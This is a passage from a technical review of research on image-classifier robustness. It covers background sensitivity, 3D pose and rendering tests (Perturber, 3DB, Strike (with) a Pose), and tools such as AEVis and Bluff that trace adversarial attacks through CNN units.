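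Measuring the background gap for both versions of ResNet50 would separate the two causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversarially trained network gets 60% of objects right on backgrounds of the same class and 55% on random ones. It would then be weak at recognizing objects, but backgrounds would hardly mislead it. If it gets 80% and 60%, it recognizes objects well except when the background suggests a different class. The network could score 12.3% on the worst-case test in either case.

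Researchers could make this test stricter by scoring both networks only on objects that both recognize when the background is of the same class. Zhang and Zhu took a similar precaution when they shuffled image patches. Their undertrained control network would also work here.

Showing the object alone would help as well. *Noise or Signal* includes a set of objects on plain black, and *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three neutral backgrounds: black, white and random noise whose strength falls with frequency, roughly as in natural photographs. Using several is sensible because a network could cope badly with large black areas, and if black were the only background, that would look like weak recognition of the object. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek, 2025) combines the unaltered photographs and the versions with new backgrounds in one dataset of 434,121 images, so anyone who tests a network on it can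 measure accuracy on both.

The Perturber paper makes none of these comparisons, so its result supports only the claim that this adversarially trained network identifies fewer objects correctly than its standard counterpart on adversarial backgrounds. The thesis summary's claim that such models depend more on backgrounds to make their predictions needs different evidence. If an adversarially trained network used the background as a clue, it would beat the standard one on background-only images, and its wrong answers on mixed images would tend to match the background's class. A network whose accuracy merely drops when the background is busy would show neither pattern.

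Still, other work suggests that the participants had noticed something real. An appendix to *Noise or Signal*, which predates the sessions' publication, compares several ways of training ResNet-50 and finds that robust training does not reduce the background gap. This is a weaker finding than Sietzen and colleagues', since the training fails to help rather than doing harm, but it includes the control that theirs lacks. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) later reported that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object.

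### Turning four objects

No existing test fitted the claim about geometric changes, so Sietzen and colleagues built one from Perturber's dog, cat, fire engine and race car. They moved the camera around each object to seven yaw angles (positions around its vertical axis), from −70° to 70° in steps of about 23.3°. They repeated this for each combination of two pitch angles (how far the camera looks down on the object) and two distances, which gave 28 views of each object, or 112 images in total.

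They did not score these images as right or wrong. Instead they measured how much each network's logits moved as the object turned. For every combination of object, pitch and distance, they made the view at −23.3° the reference, which gives 16 reference views, four per object. They noted the ten classes with the highest logits in the reference view and followed those ten through the other yaw angles. The fluctuation score of a reference view $p$ is

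$$f_p = \sum_{v} \frac{\lVert \mathbf{l}^{*}_{10} - \mathbf{l}^{v}_{10} \rVert_2}{s(\mathbf{l}^{*}_{n})}$$

Here $\mathbf{l}^{*}_{10}$ is the list of the ten reference logits, and $\mathbf{l}^{v}_{10}$ is the list of logits for the same ten classes in view $v$. The double bars denote the straight-line distance between the two lists, and $s(\mathbf{l}^{*}_{n})$ is the standard deviation of the logits of all classes in the reference view.

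An invented example with a four-class network shows how it behaves. The object is a husky, and in the reference view the logits are 7 for husky, 4 for wolf, 3 for cat and 0 for fire engine, with a standard deviation of 2.5. We follow only the top two classes, husky and wolf, and the other two logits stay the same throughout.

| View | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Distance from reference | Divided by 2.5 |
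|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First rotated view | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Second rotated view | 5.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The first distance is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and the second is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} = 2.5$, so the fluctuation score is 3.0. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores comparable across networks whose logits have different scales. If another network's logits were all twice as large, its distances and standard deviation would both double, so its score would still be 3.0.

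In the first rotated view, the network correctly classifies the image as a husky, with higher confidence than before. In the second, it misclassifies the image as a wolf. Yet the first view adds twice as much to the score, because the formula treats a change towards the correct answer the same as a change away from it.

The score also counts some changes that have no effect. For example, adding 2 to each of ten logits moves them a distance of about 6.3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network with a high fluctuation score therefore has output that varies with viewpoint, but it does not necessarily fail.

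The adversarially trained ResNet50 had a considerably higher average score than the standard one for three of the four objects. The researchers conclude that the adversarially trained model "can be indeed more vulnerable" to rotation.

Three out of four alone is weak evidence. If each object were equally likely to favour either network, there would still be a 5 in 16 (31%) chance that at least three objects favoured the network the researchers expected. The size of the differences adds some support. The 112 images add less than their number suggests because they repeat the same objects (28 of them show the same dog), so the sample for a claim about objects in general is four.

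Participants had rotated the same four objects in Perturber. Sietzen and colleagues write that their experiments replicated the observations with a different architecture and natural images, but only the background test used photographs. The rotation test used a different network with the same objects, so a peculiarity of the rendered dog, such as a flat-looking coat, could have produced both the participants' impression and the measurement.

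Testing only yaw also narrows the claim, since participants had tried zooming and tilting too. The test includes two camera distances, but the formula compares each view only with a reference at the same distance, so a network's outputs could differ completely between near and far views without raising its score. Comparing the existing images across distances would have provided a simple test of zoom.

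Measuring accuracy would also be useful. For each of the 112 images, a researcher could record whether the top class is any kind of dog, cat, fire engine or race car, as appropriate, and how far the best correct logit lies above the best wrong one. In the invented case, this margin is 3 in the reference view, 7 in the first rotated view and −0.5 in the second. It rises when the network becomes more confident in the right answer and is negative exactly when the network is wrong. It would also show whether the adversarially trained network had recognized the objects in the reference views. If it hadn't, the fluctuations among its top ten classes would matter little.

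### Reusing robust early layers

The remaining experiment tested a way of building a network. Mixing layers from different models in Perturber had suggested that a network gains some robustness when its early layers come from an adversarially trained network.

In such a mixture, the standard model's late layers receive features that differ somewhat from those they learned to use. Sietzen therefore turned the idea into a training procedure. It first trains one network adversarially and copies its early layers, for example the first two ResNet blocks, into a new network. It then freezes the copied layers, so that training can't change them, and trains the rest on ordinary images.

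The late layers can then adapt to the robust features. Freezing the early layers matters because ordinary training might otherwise gradually undo what they had learned. The procedure is useful largely because adversarial training is slow, and this way it only has to be done once before the layers can be reused in any number of new networks.

One plausible reason it could work is that an attack has to pass through the early layers before it reaches the rest of the network. If those layers respond less to tiny coordinated changes in the pixels, the late layers receive features closer to those of the clean image. Whatever gets through could still cause a misclassification, so one would expect partial protection at best.

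Sietzen tested the procedure on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and reports that the resulting network resisted adversarial examples better. He calls the loss of accuracy "negligible" in his poster but gives no figure, and refers readers to his master's thesis for details. Whether the procedure is worth using depends on the size of that loss. Full adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the library's ResNet50 by 18 points. A method that gave a modest part of the protection would be attractive if it lowered accuracy by one or two points, but much less so if it lowered it by ten.

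Anyone repeating the test would need to settle what to copy, because "the first two blocks" is ambiguous. A ResNet-18 has eight blocks in four groups of two, and people also call each group a "block", so the phrase could mean a quarter of the eight blocks or half of them.

A control network would show where the protection comes from. It would go through the same three steps, but with early layers copied from a standard network. If it resisted attacks equally well, freezing would explain the protection. The attacks would also have to use gradients from the complete new network, not from another model.

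The procedure was tested for resistance to computed attacks, but not for how the new network handles backgrounds and rotation. The two tests above would measure this. If the sensitivity to backgrounds arises in the early layers, the new network should inherit it along with the robustness. If it does not, a network could perhaps gain some protection from attacks without being more easily misled by a background such as a street or a lawn.

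## Independent experiments and systematic search

Sietzen and colleagues' background test did not show whether backgrounds misled the adversarially trained ResNet50 or whether it recognized fewer objects in general. A few months later, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) tested adversarially trained networks in a way that largely separates the two explanations. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, they added noise to either the object or its background and compared the damage. They don't cite the Perturber paper, so they seem to have reached the question independently.

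### Noise on the object, noise on the background

This test requires knowing which pixels belong to the object. Hired workers outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, including dog, cat, car, truck and ship. For each of roughly 5,000 test photographs, the researchers added random noise inside the outline in one copy and outside it in another. They ran ten trials at each of seven noise strengths, or about 350,000 trials per network.

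Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy when the noise covers the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ its accuracy when the noise covers the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The numerator is large when noise on the object does much more harm than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average. If the average is 65%, for example, the two accuracies can be at most 100% and 30%, a gap of 70 points. Here are three invented networks:

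| Network | Noise on object | Noise on background | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 0.43 |
| B | 70% | 80% | 0.20 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 0.11 |

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest average RFS of all the groups that Moayeri and colleagues tested, much lower than that of standard ResNets.

Weak recognition is a less likely explanation here than in the Background Challenge. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer to choose among the ten classes. On the unaltered photographs, the accuracies were close together:

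| | Standard | Trained against L2 attacks of size 1.0 | Trained against L2 attacks of size 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| ResNet50 | 99.1% | 97.3% | 93.8% |

The two versions of ResNet50 that Sietzen and colleagues probably compared differ by 18 points on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but by only about five here. The size of the training attacks also had little effect on RFS, although it clearly affected accuracy. If weak recognition were the cause, the networks trained against smaller attacks should have looked noticeably better.

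The adversarially trained networks came from the same software library that Sietzen and colleagues used. If "3/255" in the Perturber paper is a misprint for 3.0, both groups tested the same ResNet50. Their agreement, reached by two different methods, is then good evidence about that network, but weaker evidence about adversarial training in general than matching results from two separately trained networks would be.

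A network can also have a low RFS either because background noise harms it more or because noise on the object harms it less. In the invented table, networks B and C both score lower than A, but background noise harms B no more than it harms A. B scores lower only because noise on the object harms it less. So the score alone can't show that an adversarially trained network handles backgrounds worse in absolute terms.

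In another test, Moayeri and colleagues replaced the whole background with plain grey and measured accuracy again. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled images, lost the most accuracy. This suggests that these networks had been using something in the background, since plain grey contains nothing that would interfere with recognising the object. The test isn't conclusive, because an object on flat grey is an unusual picture, which could itself lower accuracy.

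The object's class mattered too. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship, and the networks relied on water and coastlines. A user who tried only Perturber's dog, cat, race car and fire engine could easily misjudge how much a network depends on backgrounds.

These differences would also have been hard to see in Grad-CAM maps, a common kind of visual explanation. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well these maps overlapped with the outlined objects and found that the average overlap was similar across models even where RFS differed greatly. The maps for two models can therefore highlight the same part of an image even though the models respond differently when the background changes. Participants in the Perturber sessions found the background effect by changing the background and reading the predictions, which was probably the better approach.

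### Which findings were new

Sietzen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody in machine learning had yet discussed the vulnerability of adversarially trained models to new backgrounds and yaw rotation. This claim is too broad for backgrounds, because *Noise or Signal*, which they cite, had already found that adversarial training doesn't help. They could fairly claim only new evidence that it makes models more vulnerable to new backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues call their own result somewhat surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to attacks, which suggested that adversarial training might help.

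The claim about rotation is narrower and holds up better. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues had shown in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) that simply rotating or shifting a flat image can make a network misclassify it. In Perturber, rotating the image corresponds to rolling the camera rather than circling the object. Researchers were also asking how tolerance of spatial changes relates to resistance to attacks. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a paper on balancing the two, cites Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam's *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*. Because the general question was not new, the claim in the Perturber paper depends on the specific case of an adversarially trained network and an object that turns around its vertical axis.

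That kind of turn was already a documented problem for ordinary networks. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated 3D objects in every direction and recorded how an image classifier labeled them. They also built a simple graphical tool that lets people pose an object themselves and look for views that fool the classifier. This makes the tool a closer predecessor of Perturber than the digit-drawing pages and attack demonstrations, though the Perturber paper doesn't cite it.

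### Letting a computer choose the pose

Alcorn and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and things found on streets, each matching an ImageNet class. A pose consists of three angles and three position coordinates. The simplest search picks all six values at random, renders the object on a plain background and classifies the image with Inception-v3, a later network in the same family as Perturber's.

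For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of random poses. It was right 83.2% of the time on ordinary views, for which the researchers turned each object in 30-degree steps at three moderate distances without tilting it. The random poses included upside-down buses and buses far from the camera, and the correct answers clustered among nearby objects. The 3.09% therefore measures accuracy across possible poses, not across photographs, which rarely show objects such as buses from below.

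A second experiment more closely resembles using a slider. The researchers started from poses that the network had classified correctly and tried 100 random values for one parameter at a time. They recorded how often the classification failed and the smallest change that made it fail. The table gives medians for the three angles.

| Rotation | Share of random changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
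|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

These figures probably overstate how fragile the network is around a standard side view. The starting poses came from the random search, so many of them were odd views that the network barely recognized.

The researchers also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong answer. This is a targeted attack, but it changes the pose instead of the pixels. It needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each pose parameter, which an ordinary renderer can't supply. They estimated it by rendering the object twice for each parameter $w_i$, once slightly above and once slightly below its current value:

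$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

The step $h$ was 0.001. The method represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree were treated as close, which gave nine numbers in total. Each step of the search needs 18 renders, two per number, so a 100-step run needs 1,800. For the median object and target, this method reached the chosen wrong class in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search that concentrated on promising distances. With so few parameters, random search works surprisingly well, and it is far easier to program.

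Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet, an older network. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The wrong labels are more informative, since ResNet-50 gave the same one as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, far more often than chance would produce among 1,000 classes.

They then trained AlexNet on the difficult poses. For the objects in the training set, its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognize those particular 3D models from all sides without learning much about buses in general. Someone who found a weakness with Perturber and trained on rendered views of the same dog to fix it might likewise see little improvement on other dogs.

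This study and the one described next both confirm that a new viewpoint can make an ordinary classifier fail. Neither included networks trained to resist pixel attacks, so they don't test Sietzen and colleagues' claim that adversarial training makes the problem worse.

### 3DB

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of search into a general tool. The user supplies 3D objects, backgrounds and a vision model, then chooses controls such as orientation, zoom or texture. A search policy, such as a grid search or one the user writes, selects which combinations of settings to render. A central program distributes the scenes among many machines, which render them and run the model, and it records every result.

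Afterwards, the user explores the results in a dashboard. It can plot accuracy against two controls as a heat map, average over a control, or show only the results for one setting of it. The user chooses that setting with a slider, which selects from scenes the computer has already tested, whereas a slider in Perturber creates a new scene.

The case studies all used a standard ResNet-18. In one, the researchers put 3D objects into 20 panoramic surroundings that also supplied the lighting. Average accuracy at a place labelled "gray pier" was a fifth of that in a "factory yard". They then tested a coffee mug in 408 surroundings, and the network did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst with indoor and city scenes. One might have expected a network that relies on context to do best indoors, where mugs usually are.

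Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the mug was easier to recognize against some backgrounds because they were less cluttered. They counted the edges in each background and found that the mug was harder to recognize in front of the more complex ones. The background effect in the Perturber sessions could likewise come from clutter, or it could come from a missing clue. The mug results favour clutter, and Moayeri and colleagues' ship results favour missing clues, so both probably occur.

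The mug was a poor choice of object in one respect, because ResNet-18 recognized it only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on plain white, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. The experiment shows which backgrounds help or hurt recognition of this mug, but the results might have been different for an object that the network recognized more easily.

The tool also found a failure that depended on two controls at once. The network generally recognized an orange well at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene.

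Another case study repeated the texture experiment without style transfer, by wrapping household objects in the skins of animals such as zebras and crocodiles. On images the network had classified correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%, and the predictions usually followed the new texture more than the shape. One exception was a pitcher, which the network most often called a vase. Like Perturber's morphing grid, this test leaves the background unchanged, so it avoids one of the objections to the original cue-conflict pictures. It also covers many more combinations, with 56 object-texture pairs in varied poses.

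A map of accuracy over the mug's surface unexpectedly showed that the network did worse when the inside was visible. The researchers guessed that the network relied on seeing coffee, since photographs of mugs usually include some. They added a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, then rendered it from many angles. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" the most likely prediction, while adding water moved the predictions towards "bucket". One researcher went from the idea to the finished result in less than a day.

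In this example, the automated search found the pattern, but a person had to notice it and think of coffee. No setting of the original controls would have tested that idea.

### Twenty sliders, five settings each

An automated search can cover far more scenes than a person, but it can't cover everything. Suppose a tool has 20 parameters, roughly Perturber's number, and each has five settings, one of which leaves the scene as it was. A full grid contains

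$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

scenes. Leclerc and colleagues processed about 100 images per second in their main experiments. Each image took around 15 seconds to render, so some 1,500 renders must have been running at once. At that speed, the full grid would take about 30,000 years.

Most of those scenes change nearly everything at once, and few people would want to see them. Limiting how many parameters may differ from the original scene takes much less computation. There are 20 × 4 = 80 ways to change one parameter, and 190 × 16 = 3,040 ways to change two.

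| Parameters changed at once | Scenes, including the original | Time at 100 images per second |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 81 | Under a second |
| At most two | 3,121 | 31 seconds |
| At most three | 76,081 | 13 minutes |
| At most four | 1,316,401 | 3.7 hours |
| Any number | About 95 trillion | About 30,000 years |

A person who looks at each scene for five seconds would need about seven minutes for the 81 scenes in the first row and more than four hours for those in the second. In an hour-long session, they could check all the single changes but less than a quarter of the pairs, even without pausing. People can do better when they have a good idea of where to look, or worse when they keep returning to the same few controls, as participants in the Perturber sessions did.

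Five settings are also too few for some parameters. Five angles spread evenly around a full circle are 72 degrees apart, but Alcorn and colleagues found that a turn of about ten degrees could be enough to cause an error. Steps of ten degrees need 36 settings for one angle and 36³ = 46,656 combinations for all three. Dragging a slider slowly covers the values in between, which is one advantage over a coarse grid.

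Random sampling avoids the problem of the full grid if failures are reasonably common. If a fraction $f$ of all scenes makes the model fail, the chance that $n$ random scenes include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of scenes cause a failure ($f$ = 1%), testing 300 random scenes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the tool has six parameters or 20. If one scene in a million causes a failure, the same chance requires about three million scenes, which would take a little over eight hours at 3DB's speed.

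This suggests a way to provide the guidance that Perturber lacks with little computation. Perturber runs at 5 frames per second on the MacBook when comparing two models, so it could test 300 random scenes in one minute. A browser could run that search before the user begins, then offer the worst scenes as starting points. The search would find only the more common failures, but it is sensible to examine those first.

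A search program still needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and that rule is hard to write for morphed animals. Someone also has to decide which of the errors it finds share a cause and which would matter outside the simulation. If a model is wrong on 17% of scenes, about the error rate on ordinary views of Alcorn and colleagues' objects, then the 3,121 scenes in the second row contain about 530 errors. The two methods therefore work well together, because the computer can estimate how often a change causes errors and a person with a slider can work out what kind of errors they are.

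### Do rendered scenes stand in for photographs?

Any result found this way might be specific to computer graphics. Sietzen and colleagues defend their use of rendered scenes with two earlier studies. They cite Aubry and Russell (2015) as finding that CNNs respond consistently to simple rendered objects and to natural images, and Gaidon and colleagues (2016) as finding that the gap between synthetic and real images is fairly small for high-level vision algorithms. The second study concerned software that tracks several objects through a video, which is a different task from classifying images.

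Perturber also needs more than similar responses on average. A user who sees the model fail on a rendered dog wants to know whether it would fail on a photograph of the same scene. A network could respond similarly to most renders and photographs but still label the two differently in borderline cases, where a small difference in the picture changes the result.

Alcorn and colleagues tested this more directly. According to the supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose*, they found photographs of real objects, removed each object with an image editor, and rendered a matching 3D model in its place. Inception-v3 gave the render and the photograph the same top label in 40 of 56 pairs (71.4%). That is substantial agreement given 1,000 possible labels, but the top label changed in the other 16 pairs.

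They also made 3D renders based on 150 photographs that the network had misclassified. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network misclassified 98.3% of the renders too, but it fails on most unusual poses anyway, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. When the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture, the network classified about 45% of the renders correctly. Whatever had made those photographs difficult was often missing from the clean 3D version, so a tool that uses rendered scenes may not reveal some real weaknesses.

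Alcorn and colleagues' choice of objects probably made their renders easier to recognize. They started with about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognized with high confidence. Leclerc and colleagues' objects varied more. In easy poses on a white background, ResNet-18 recognized the lemon every time, compared with 76% for photographs of lemons, but it recognized the bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for photographs. The gap between renders and photographs therefore depends on the object. An unconvincing 3D car could also be one reason for the low "racer" probabilities in Perturber.

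The best test compared renders with photographs of real objects in a real room. Leclerc and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of a studio and searched it for scenes, choosing five for each object that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then used a phone app that laid the render over the camera view to place the physical object in the same position, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

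Because half the chosen renders were errors, chance agreement would be 50%, and the observed figure is 70% of the way from there to perfect agreement. This strongly supports using simulation to find failures. However, about one result in seven did not carry over, so it is still worth photographing a few real examples before acting on an important weakness found in a rendered scene.

These results only partly transfer to Perturber. 3DB spent around 15 seconds on each render in a detailed setting, while Perturber has to draw a scene in a fraction of a second. Leclerc and colleagues also found lower agreement for metal objects, such as a hammer, than for objects made of simpler materials, such as a bowl. Perturber's fire engine and race car are both shiny, so results for its dog and cat may be more reliable in this respect, although fur is also hard to render.

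### Transformers and models trained on captions

Most of these tests used CNNs, but Moayeri and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let distant patches influence each other directly. Transformers generally tolerated noise better than ResNets. As the noise became stronger, transformers also became relatively less sensitive to the background, while ResNets changed little. Transformers coped well with grey backgrounds too, so the weakness that Perturber's users noticed in a CNN may be less serious in some other kinds of network.

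Training still affected RFS. CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, and the versions tested tended to have lower RFS than comparable networks trained on class labels, for both ResNets and transformers. Background sensitivity therefore also occurs in networks that were not trained to resist attacks, and learning from captions did not remove it.

Of these networks, CLIP is the most similar to the vision-language models that now answer questions about pictures, but the versions tested date from 2022 or earlier. Current models are much larger and were trained on far more images, so the old percentages are poor estimates of how often current models fail. The same rendered views would still be a useful test, but scoring would need care. A model that answers in free text might call a tilted fire engine "a red vehicle lying on its side", which is correct but matches no ImageNet label.

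## Case studies with tools that trace attacks through a network

A photograph altered by a computed attack looks the same as the original, but the network labels it differently, often with high confidence. The user can't see what changed, as they could with a rotated dog or a new background. Several research groups have built tools that start from attacks computed in advance and help experts look for the responsible units inside the network. Perturber also has an attack slider, but it shows only the units that the user selects from a menu. Most of the other tools rank the units or images for the user, and the choice of ranking largely determines what an expert finds.

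### Why the most active units mislead

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced AEVis in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They developed it with two experts from the team that won the adversarial attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. These experts usually explained a prediction by looking at the units with the highest activations.

This can go wrong when a picture contains a second object. When ResNet-101, a CNN with 101 layers, processed a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, its most active unit was one that responds to balls, which have little to do with recognizing a sheepdog. A unit for dog heads came second.

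AEVis looks instead for the smallest set of units that can produce the prediction without the others. Let $N$ be all the units, $p(x)$ the network's prediction for image $x$, and $p(x; N_s)$ its prediction when only the subset $N_s$ contributes. The selected set is

$$N^{opt} = \arg\min_{N_s \subseteq N} \big(p(x) - p(x; N_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|N_s|^2$$

The left-hand term grows as the prediction moves away from the original, and the right-hand term grows with the number of units kept. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Here is an invented network with three units and $\lambda = 0.01$:

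| Units kept | Probability of "sheepdog" | Squared change | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, ear, ball | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| Head, ear | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Head, ball | 0.62 | 0.0784 | 0.04 | 0.118 |
| Head | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.100 |

Keeping the head and ear units gives the lowest total. This selection excludes the ball unit, even if it is highly active, because removing it hardly changes the prediction. Liu and colleagues call the selected units and the connections between them a datapath.

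A real network has far too many subsets to try. Liu and colleagues therefore treated all the positions of one filter as a single unit, solved the problem one layer at a time, and replaced the choice between keeping and dropping unit $j$ with a dial $z_j$ that runs from 0 to 1. They then estimated the effect of turning the dials down:

$$p(x) - p(x; z) \approx \sum_j (1 - z_j)\; a_j \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_j}$$

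Here $a_j$ holds the activations of unit $j$, and the derivative measures how much the prediction responds to them. If the ball unit has a large activation but a derivative near zero, its term is close to zero. The estimate is fast because it requires only one backward pass through the network. It is also rough, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and the formula uses it to predict the effect of removing a unit. The method also selects units in each layer as if all the other layers were intact, so the units selected across all layers may not preserve the prediction when combined.

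For the sheepdog, the five highest-ranked units included some that responded to dog ears and heads, but none that responded to the ball. One unit puzzled the researchers because it responded to white stripes with black edges. When they loaded more sheepdog photographs, they noticed that these dogs often have a white strip between their dark eyes, where the unit was highly active.

### A panda that became a monkey

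One of the experts used AEVis to study a photograph of a panda's head. The winning team's attack had altered 1,000 photographs, which reduced ResNet-101's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.9%. The network labelled the altered panda as a guenon, a kind of monkey. The expert added ten more panda photographs whose altered versions were also labelled as guenons, so that the datapath would not depend on a single picture.

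AEVis first showed how similar the activations for the normal and attacked pandas were in each layer. The similarity was almost 1 near the input, dropped sharply at one layer in the middle, and reached 0 by the end. The expert opened the layer with the drop and selected the unit whose activation differed most between the two groups. This unit responds to black patches that resemble a panda's ear. It had responded to the ear in the normal photograph but not in the attacked one. In the next layer, a unit that responds to panda faces also failed to respond to the attacked photograph, which explained why the network no longer recognized a panda.

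To find out why the network classified the panda as a monkey, the expert compared the attacked panda image with photographs of guenons. A unit for monkey faces was highly active in the top right corner of the attacked image, where a dark strip lies between two bright ones, much as on a guenon's face.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended this work in a paper with the same title, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, and asked the same expert to examine the panda image again. The new version of AEVis lets users select part of a unit's activation map and trace which earlier units contributed to it. The expert selected the area around the missing ear and traced it back to a unit that detects boundaries between black and white, which had responded to the normal image but not to the attacked one. Traces from two later layers led to the same unit, so the expert concluded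 that its failure was the root cause.

The explanation for the monkey changed too. The dark strip between light patches also appears in the normal photograph, where the network did not detect a monkey, so the strip alone can't explain the error. Tracing further back led to a unit that detects animal eyes. The attack had altered a small spot in the same corner so that the network detected an eye there, and the expert concluded that this false eye led it to detect a monkey's face.

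The two explanations of the missing ear are compatible, since missing a boundary could lead the network to miss the ear. But the identified root cause moved to an earlier layer once the tool could trace further back, and the attack must have affected even earlier layers before it reached the boundary unit. Checking the normal photograph would have shown that the first explanation of the monkey was incomplete.

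One could test the root cause directly by copying the boundary unit's activations from the normal panda image into the network while it processes the attacked one. If the label returned to "panda", the diagnosis would have strong support. If it stayed "guenon", the boundary unit would be at most one of several causes. Neither paper reports this test. AEVis does turn units down while it selects a datapath, but this checks whether a set of units is enough to keep a prediction, not whether one unit caused an error.

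In another case, the network classified an attacked image of a cannon as a racket. The expert attributed this to the network's failure to detect the wheel, to streaks on the ground that resembled a racket's net, and to a gun mount that resembled its throat. The attacked panda image also fooled VGG-16, an older network that the attack was not designed for. VGG-16 labelled the panda a beagle with a probability of 46%, and the other expert found that a unit that detects black dog noses had responded to the panda's ear.

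These explanations are plausible, but people are good at finding resemblances once they know the wrong answer. One could test this by showing experts the activation map of a randomly chosen unit and asking them to explain the error with it. If their explanations were equally convincing, a convincing explanation would be weak evidence that AEVis had found the right unit.

### When two datapaths are equally good

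Cao and colleagues found that when several units in a network detect nearly the same thing, the 2018 method can choose among them almost at random. In a small CNN trained on CIFAR10, they extracted two almost equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer, each containing a different unit that detected deer heads. If the normal panda's datapath used one such unit and the attacked panda's used its near-duplicate, AEVis would show a difference even though the network had detected the same feature in both images.

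The 2020 version extracts the datapaths one after another and adds a penalty for differing from those already found. For image $x^i$ it solves

$$z^{i} = \arg\min_{z \in [0,1]^n} \big(p(x^i) - p(x^i; z)\big)^2 + \lambda |z| + \gamma \sum_{j<i} \lVert z^{j} - z \rVert_2$$

The list $z$ now holds an adjustable value for every filter in the network. A larger $\gamma$ makes the datapaths more similar. This reduces spurious differences, but it also makes the size of the differences on the screen depend partly on the researchers' choice of $\gamma$.

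Nobody knows the true datapath of an image, so Cao and colleagues couldn't measure the accuracy of their extraction method directly. They counted how often the datapaths showed the pattern they expected, in which the attacked image moves away from its original class and towards the wrong one throughout the last eight layers. They compared each attacked image with the five photographs of the wrong class whose datapaths were most similar to its own. On a set of 100 classes, they found an average of 0.209 such patterns per attacked image with their method and 0.123 with an earlier one.

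With five comparisons per image, 0.209 means the pattern appeared in about 4% of comparisons. The criterion is strict, and a less regular version of the pattern may be more common, but the tidy separation and merging in the panda case seems unusual. The higher score also doesn't prove that the new datapaths are more faithful to the network, because a method that created the expected pattern by mistake would also score well.

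### Following hundreds of attacked images

AEVis is built for examining a few images closely, whereas *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) summarizes many, with more than 900 attacked images for a single ImageNet class. Bluff uses Inception-V1, the same architecture as Perturber. The user chooses an original class and a target class, and Bluff shows how targeted PGD attacks of different strengths make the network misclassify images of the first as the second.

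For each image, Bluff takes the highest activation of a unit at any position. The unit's importance for a set of images $S$ is the median of these values:

$$I_d(S) = \operatorname*{median}_{x \in S}\; \max_{h,w} A_d(x)[h,w]$$

$A_d(x)$ is the activation map of unit $d$ for image $x$, and $h$ and $w$ index positions in it. If the highest activations in five images are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, the median is 3, but the one unusual image raises the mean to 10.4.

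In each layer, Bluff selects the ten most important units for normal images of the original class and the ten most important for the target class. It adds the top five for successfully attacked images at each of ten attack strengths. The screen groups the units by whether they matter to the original class, the target class, both, or only the attacked images. To weight a connection between two units, Bluff takes the earlier unit's activation map and applies the filter weights that link the pair. It finds the highest result for each image and again uses the median of these values. Das and colleagues call the units and connections together "activation pathways."

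To find where an attack has most effect, Bluff subtracts a unit's importance for normal images from its importance for attacked ones:

$$E_d = I_d(\text{attacked}) - I_d(\text{normal})$$

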